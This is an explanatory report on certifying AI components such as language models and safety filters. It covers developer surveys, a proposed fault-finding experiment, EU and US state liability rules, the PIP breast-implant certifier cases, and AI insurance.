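Developers and managers know more about AI than the people in these surveys, but they still sometimes misread labels. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI as users, engineers or experts, and showed them labels for two image-recognition models. The labels had coloured ratings for energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness. Five interviewees had worked with at least one of the researchers before, which may have made them more favourable to the idea of labelling.

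One software developer liked the label because "it helps me to land on a decision immediately". Labels are meant to speed up decisions, but this can be a drawback if the reader misunderstands what the label measures. Robustness here meant resistance to deliberately altered images, but a solution engineer thought it meant that the model rarely hallucinates. Someone who chose a language model with that misunderstanding might not test whether it invents facts.

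A label can also change what people pay attention to. Early in the interviews, participants who talked about performance mostly meant the quality of a model's predictions. After seeing labels that included energy use, they mentioned energy and accuracy equally often, 20 times each. A certificate could prompt further checking in the same way. If the certificate for the hiring firm's filter included the line "French: not tested", a developer would be more likely to think of testing French.

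The interviewees disagreed about who should issue labels. Many wanted a central, official or independent authority but struggled to name one, and nearly half worried that an authority might not be objective. One thought it could be "bribed". Another said a central body was necessary because otherwise everyone could make up their own label. A self-employed developer liked having access to the certification method because he could then check whether a model worked as he expected. The head of an AI start-up doubted that he could rely on a label and preferred to test models himself.

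An independent body can reconcile these positions by issuing the certificate and publishing its test method, so that developers can repeat part of the assessment. This would not help with confidential evidence, but it would suit components that customers can run themselves, such as a safety filter or a document reader.

Surveys suggest that people distinguish between kinds of certificates when told the difference. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, found that self-certification made a negligible difference to how trustworthy people considered an AI system. For high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the application itself more than one for the development process or the management system. A buyer who sees only a badge on a website still has to find out which kind of certificate it represents.

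### What developers check before they adopt a model

Knowing how careful developers are now helps in judging whether certificates would make them less careful. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 producers and 95 consumers of language models in April and May 2026. The producers publish models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and the consumers had used such models in applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 7% of invited producers and 5% of invited consumers took part. People who answer such surveys are probably more interested in the subject than most, so the results may overstate how much checking developers do.

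Consumers most often rated a model's size as critical to their choice (40.3%), followed by its documentation (37.5%) and licence (34.7%). Fewer rated benchmark results (26.4%), disclosure of the base model (25%) or a well-known organisation behind the model (12.5%) as critical. The last figure may be good news for certification, because it suggests that these developers are not easily influenced by a well-known name, though people do not always know what influences them.

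Model documentation is often incomplete. Only 22% of producers said they fully document more than four-fifths of their models, and producers blamed lack of time more than secrecy. Readers may also look for information in the wrong place. 65% of producers put evaluation results in the README file, while the largest group of consumers, 37.7%, expected them in the model card. Part of this mismatch may come from wording, because the README file on Hugging Face normally serves as the model card.

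Among consumers asked for their three main worries about reusing a model, 42.1% named performance that does not match the supplier's claims. One consumer had found that many models fell short of their official documentation. An independent certificate could address this worry by replacing the supplier's figures with an assessor's. Fewer consumers (20%) named hidden bias, so an employer cannot assume that the developer of its hiring tool has checked for it.

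### How far back developers can see

Only 31.4% of consumers and 27.9% of producers had been able to trace a model's lineage, the chain of earlier models it was derived from, beyond its immediate parent. Many had trouble because the base model was undocumented or the information was scattered across several websites.

To verify a base model, 40% of consumers used labels and model cards on the hosting platform, 34.7% used academic publications and 24.2% relied on the organisation's reputation. Only 14.7% audited the model manually or inspected its weights, compared with 24% of producers. A certificate that named the base model would therefore replace very little technical inspection, but it would give most consumers a description that somebody had checked in place of the supplier's own.

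When someone finds a flaw in a base model, developers mostly respond by testing their own product. One producer's method was to "run targeted evaluations on my model". This is reasonable, but it works only if developers hear about the flaw and know that their product derives from that model.

Ordinary testing before adoption is more common than inspecting weights, and certificates could displace more testing than inspection. Consumers said they respond to gaps in the documentation by searching other sources, running small experiments or choosing another model. One avoids using a model in anything like a real product if important information is still missing. A certificate that fills the gap also removes the reason for the experiment. Skipping it saves the developer a few days if the model is good, but the experiment might have been the last chance before release to notice a fault outside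 the certificate's scope.

The survey covered current habits, not certificates, so it cannot show how often this would happen. Critics worry, based partly on Widder and Nafus's interviews, that certificates would end a careful search for harm. The survey somewhat weakens that worry, because it found that much current checking consists of reading what suppliers have written about themselves.

### The missing experiment

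None of these studies planted faults in certified and uncertified components and counted how many faults developers caught in each. The label experiments mostly measured stated trust, and the one that measured reliance involved people using a finished system. Integrators have a different job, since they can test a component, read its certificate and change the product around it.

A useful experiment could ask developers to build a small hiring tool in one working day, all from the same document reader, language model and filter. One group would get no certificates, another would see only a seal, and a third would get certificates listing the version tested, the results and the conditions of use. The researchers would record which tests the developers ran and which faults they found.

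The choice of faults matters. One fault could fall within a certificate's scope, such as a CV reader that passed assessment but misreads one type of CV. Another could fall outside it, such as a filter that was tested only in English and fails in French. The CV reader and the model could use different date formats, so that the fault appears only when a developer connects them. The supplied version of one component could also differ from the certified version, which would show whether anyone compares the two.

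If developers with certificates found fewer faults within the certified scope but more outside it, they would be dividing the work sensibly with the assessor, as supporters of component certification hope. If they found fewer faults of both kinds, the certificates would be giving false reassurance, as critics fear. Comparing the seal with the detailed certificate would show whether written conditions of use help or developers ignore them.

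Such a study need not be very large. It would need about 90 people in each of three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in the share of developers who find a given fault. At $500 each for one day's work, the 270 participants would cost $135,000, about a quarter of the cost of the hypothetical $500,000 assessment of a single language model.

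## Who answers when a certified component fails

Suppose the language model in the hiring firm's tool has a sound certificate for ranking women's and men's CVs alike. An employer in the European Union uses the tool, and it rejects qualified applicants with foreign degrees, a problem nobody tested for. One of them wants an explanation, a correction of the fault and compensation. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the duties will be roughly as follows.

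| Party | Owes the applicant | Owes others |
|---|---|---|
| Employer (deployer) | Equal treatment, notice that it uses the tool, and an explanation of the tool's role | Must follow the hiring firm's instructions, oversee the tool and report serious problems |
| Hiring firm (integrator) | Little directly | Must show authorities that the tool conforms, correct faults and give the employer instructions |
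| Model supplier | Little directly | Must give the hiring firm information and technical help |
| Certification body | Usually nothing | Must give the supplier that hired it a competent assessment |

### The employer answers first

The applicant's most direct claim is against the employer, under equality law. Rejecting people with foreign degrees can be indirect discrimination under EU law if it puts people of some ethnic origins at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it, although the law does not protect holders of foreign degrees as such. The applicant has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer then has to disprove it. Indirect discrimination does not depend on intent, so even a certificate that covered foreign degrees would not be a complete defence.

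Applicants have trouble getting the facts. In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born engineer whose degree Germany recognised as equivalent to a German one applied twice to the same company and never got an interview. The EU Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired somebody else, although its refusal to give her any information could count against it. Article 86 of the AI Act improves on this by giving applicants a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer will probably need the hiring firm's help to give that explanation.

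Courts have also begun to look past the organisation that makes the final decision. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on its score. A hiring firm that scores applicants could face the same argument, though it may handle CVs only on the employer's behalf. In the United States, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a claim could proceed on the theory that a screening vendor had acted as the employer's agent. The court did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

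### Article 25 and the suppliers

The hiring firm is the tool's provider under the AI Act because it sells the finished system under its own name. Article 25, as adopted in 2024, sets out when someone else takes on that role. An employer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a purpose that makes it high-risk. The last rule would apply to an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants.

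The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate by supplying information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with all of a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to carry them out.

Article 25 also requires the hiring firm and each of its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. A certificate does not replace this agreement, but the parties could attach one and add what it lacks, such as a promise to announce updates. Suppliers can still protect their trade secrets, so the firm may not get everything it asks for.

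Developers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The developer of a free document reader therefore needs no agreement with the hiring firm, but the developer of a free language model does. It is unclear how such an agreement would work for a model that thousands of strangers download. Since August 2025, a separate rule has required suppliers of general-purpose models to document them for integrators, but most open-source models are exempt. A firm that builds on free components may so be responsible for the whole tool while its suppliers owe it very little.

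Regulators enforce these duties, and the applicant can complain to them, but the Act gives her no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

### Strict liability for software, from December 2026

The revised Product Liability Directive provides for compensation and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

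If a defective component makes the finished product defective, and the product's maker had agreed to include it, the product's maker and the component's maker can each be liable for the full amount. The component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the product maker's instructions. Written conditions of use would be valuable evidence because they show what the component maker expected of the larger product. The directive does not cover free software developed outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

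A certificate is not a defence under the directive. Courts consider all the circumstances, and Blycha and colleagues note that under Article 7(2) these include reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can avoid liability if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect, but not if following a voluntary standard did. Breaking a mandatory safety rule, however, can lead the court to presume that the product was defective, so evidence of non-compliance carries more weight than evidence of compliance. Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the full assessment behind a certificate.

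None of this is likely to help the rejected applicant. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. According to its preamble, discrimination and purely economic loss do not by themselves lead to liability. She might have a claim if the rejection caused a medically recognised psychological illness, but that would be hard to prove. By contrast, a patient harmed because a certified transcription model got a doctor's words wrong could sue the makers of both that model and the sepsis model that used its output.

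### California drops its legal shield

Several American states have considered giving developers of certified AI some protection in court. California's Senate Bill 813 originally gave developers an affirmative defence: a developer sued over an injury or property damage could defeat the claim by showing that its model was certified at the time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis of that version, called this "civil immunity". A later version offered a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person would have had to disprove. By October 2025, Fathom, the nonprofit backing the bill, was planning to change the type of protection again, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

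The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither protection. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer could use such an audit to show that it took care, and an injured person could use it to show that the developer knew about a weakness and ignored it. The clause covers harm in general, so it could also matter in a rejected applicant's case.

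California also narrowed what auditors examine. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a draft under which an audit could assess whether a system itself met or far exceeded the law's requirements. Under the final law, an audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems, which makes it more like a management-system audit than a test of a model.

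The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). But the state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for approving independent verification organisations. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) adds that a companion law requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. Courts probably won't have to weigh one of these audits for some time.

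The weight given to a certificate may depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that legal responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on what its user could foresee and which precautions the user took, and cites the view that many AI errors are unforeseeable. Blycha and colleagues reply that a developer or user only has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. Their argument is the stronger one for hiring tools, where bias is a well-known fault. A developer could hardly call a bias unforeseeable because an assessor had tested for a different one. Since October 2025, California's employment rules have also treated the quality, scope and recency of a company's anti-bias testing as relevant to discrimination claims.

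### Connecticut and Ohio

Connecticut's pilot programme was signed into law on 2 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). Under the programme, a verified developer can present its verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, and only for the specific risks that were verified, according to the official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A developer cannot do this if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make required corrections. Verification is not admissible in enforcement cases brought by the state.

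A rejected applicant would therefore not face this evidence, since losing a job opportunity is neither an injury nor property damage. Another Connecticut law covers AI in employment decisions from October 2027, but Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note that it requires transparency and disclosure, not risk assessments.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, went much further by proposing a presumption against liability for verified AI. To overcome it, an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant had committed one of the listed wrongs, such as misleading the verifier, and that this had caused the injury. Proof that a developer had built its model carelessly might not be enough. The person most affected by a fault the verifier missed would then bear the loss.

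Fathom sees the use of verification as evidence in court as a market incentive for companies to take part. That may be right, but if verification is inaccurate, the legal benefit attracts the developers who most expect to be sued. California's clause reduces this danger because a court can ask how good the audit was.

### Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

The best-known attempt to hold a certifier responsible concerns breast implants. From 1997, the German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body under EU law that assessed the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer. In 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Because PIP went bankrupt, many women sued TÜV Rheinland.

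Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received breast implants made by PIP, sued TÜV Rheinland in the German courts for €40,000. TÜV Rheinland, which had certified PIP's quality system, had announced its visits to the company in advance and had not examined its business records. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what EU law had required of TÜV Rheinland.

In February 2017, the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim damages.

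National courts reached different conclusions. The German court dismissed Schmitt's case in June 2017 because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason to suspect PIP. In a separate case in 2020, the same court ruled that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients for breaking its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine the facts.

French courts were harsher in the end. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018, observing that PIP's purchase records would have shown it was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

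The same approach could apply to a notified body that assesses biometric AI. It might not have to search a supplier's records, but it could not ignore a customer's report that the system fails on dark-skinned faces. The certifier of the hiring firm's language model has a weaker legal relationship with the public, because its scheme is voluntary and no law gives it the task of protecting job applicants.

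A buyer who relied on a wrong certificate may have a better claim than the public. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that auditors generally owe a duty of care only to their client, but that people they specifically intended to influence can sue over negligent misstatements. A hiring firm might meet that test if the certifier wrote the certificate for integrators. But the certificate in this example is accurate, and the certifier said nothing about foreign degrees, so neither the firm nor the applicant has much basis for a claim against the certifier.

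### Checking an output and answering for it

*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) offers a theory of why some AI components are easier to buy in than others. It separates two things that buyers often confuse. Verification cost is what it takes to find out whether an output is correct and usable. Responsibility transferability is how far the obligation to stand behind the output can move to another organisation, for example through a contract, a warranty or insurance.

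A company can safely buy work as a component if the work is easy to verify and responsibility for it can be transferred. If either condition fails, Hydari and Muzaffar expect the company to keep control of the evidence, the review and the final approval, even if outside software does some of the work. For example, a lawyer remains responsible for a brief filed in court even if every citation in it has been checked perfectly. Many products combine both kinds of work, so a legal software company might sell citation checking as a component but keep the legal opinion in-house.

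An employer using the hiring tool can compare the document reader's output with the original CVs, and the reader's supplier can promise to pay for errors. But the employer rarely learns whether a decision to reject someone was right, and no contract can relieve it of its duty not to discriminate.

Certificates can lower the cost of verification in both cases. Hydari and Muzaffar also think certification, warranties and insurance can make responsibility more transferable where the law permits it. When a duty belongs to a particular person or organisation, a certificate may help with verification but does not transfer the duty.

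The theory also applies to the instructions that users add to a certified model. A recruiter who writes a preference into an AI agent's prompt has created an untested company policy with no version history. Hydari and Muzaffar call the accumulated work of finding and controlling such instructions "rule debt". The employer remains responsible for the results of these instructions.

Hydari and Muzaffar support their theory with illustrations rather than data. They also use one word for both the duty to the person harmed and the final cost, which can fall on different parties. Suppose rejected applicants win $2 million from the employer. The hiring firm has agreed by contract to reimburse up to $50,000, and the employer's insurance pays $1 million. The employer has passed on more than half the bill, but it still loses $950,000 and has to stop the discrimination.

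### Insurance tied to assessment

Insurers have reason to find out whether certificates predict harm, because they lose money if they get it wrong. A few have begun to tie cover to an assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines its AIUC-1 standard with audits and insurance. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it.

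A policy of that kind would suit a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. If it paid only when performance declined, it would not cover the hiring case, because the tool was unfair to people with foreign degrees from the first day. General business insurance may not pay either. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from liability policies.

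No published claims data appear to compare certified AI systems with uncertified ones, and useful figures would take a while to collect. If certification cut the yearly chance of a claim from 2% to 1%, an insurer would need about 2,300 policies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a single year. It would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to get certified.

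Insurance for certifiers is better established. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers of management systems to have insurance, reserves or a similar arrangement. This matters to victims because, as the PIP case showed, the manufacturer may be bankrupt by the time they sue.

### Payments, corrections and explanations

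No study appears to have compared outcomes for people harmed by certified and uncertified AI, so there is no direct evidence that certification has brought them more redress, correction or explanation. Cases from other fields show that certification can help people get these things or make them harder to get.

In the PIP litigation, certification gave the women a solvent defendant. In January 2017, the court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to make provisional payments of €3,000 each to about 20,000 women. But in Germany Schmitt received no compensation, and the Paris Court of Appeal's ruling came 11 years after inspectors discovered the fraud.

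The American company eClinicalWorks was accused of rigging its certification test. The government had paid doctors to use certified software, so it could pursue the company for causing false claims. eClinicalWorks paid a settlement and had to offer customers either corrected software or the transfer of their data to a competitor, both for free. The settlement did not compensate patients. Certification led to a correction in this case because public money depended on the certificate, which is not true of most AI certificates today.

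Official approval can also prevent injured people from recovering damages. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review of medical devices, blocks most state-law damages claims that challenge an approved device's safety. An earlier ruling largely allowed such claims for devices cleared through the 510(k) procedure, which most AI devices use. Patients can therefore find it harder to sue over a device that regulators examined more thoroughly.

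Connecticut's pilot could produce the first evidence on AI. But it starts in October 2027 and the state must evaluate it by the end of 2028, and few lawsuits over a verified model are likely to finish in those 15 months. The suggested evaluation criteria include industry participation, innovation and the prevention of harm, but not whether people who were harmed got an explanation or any money.
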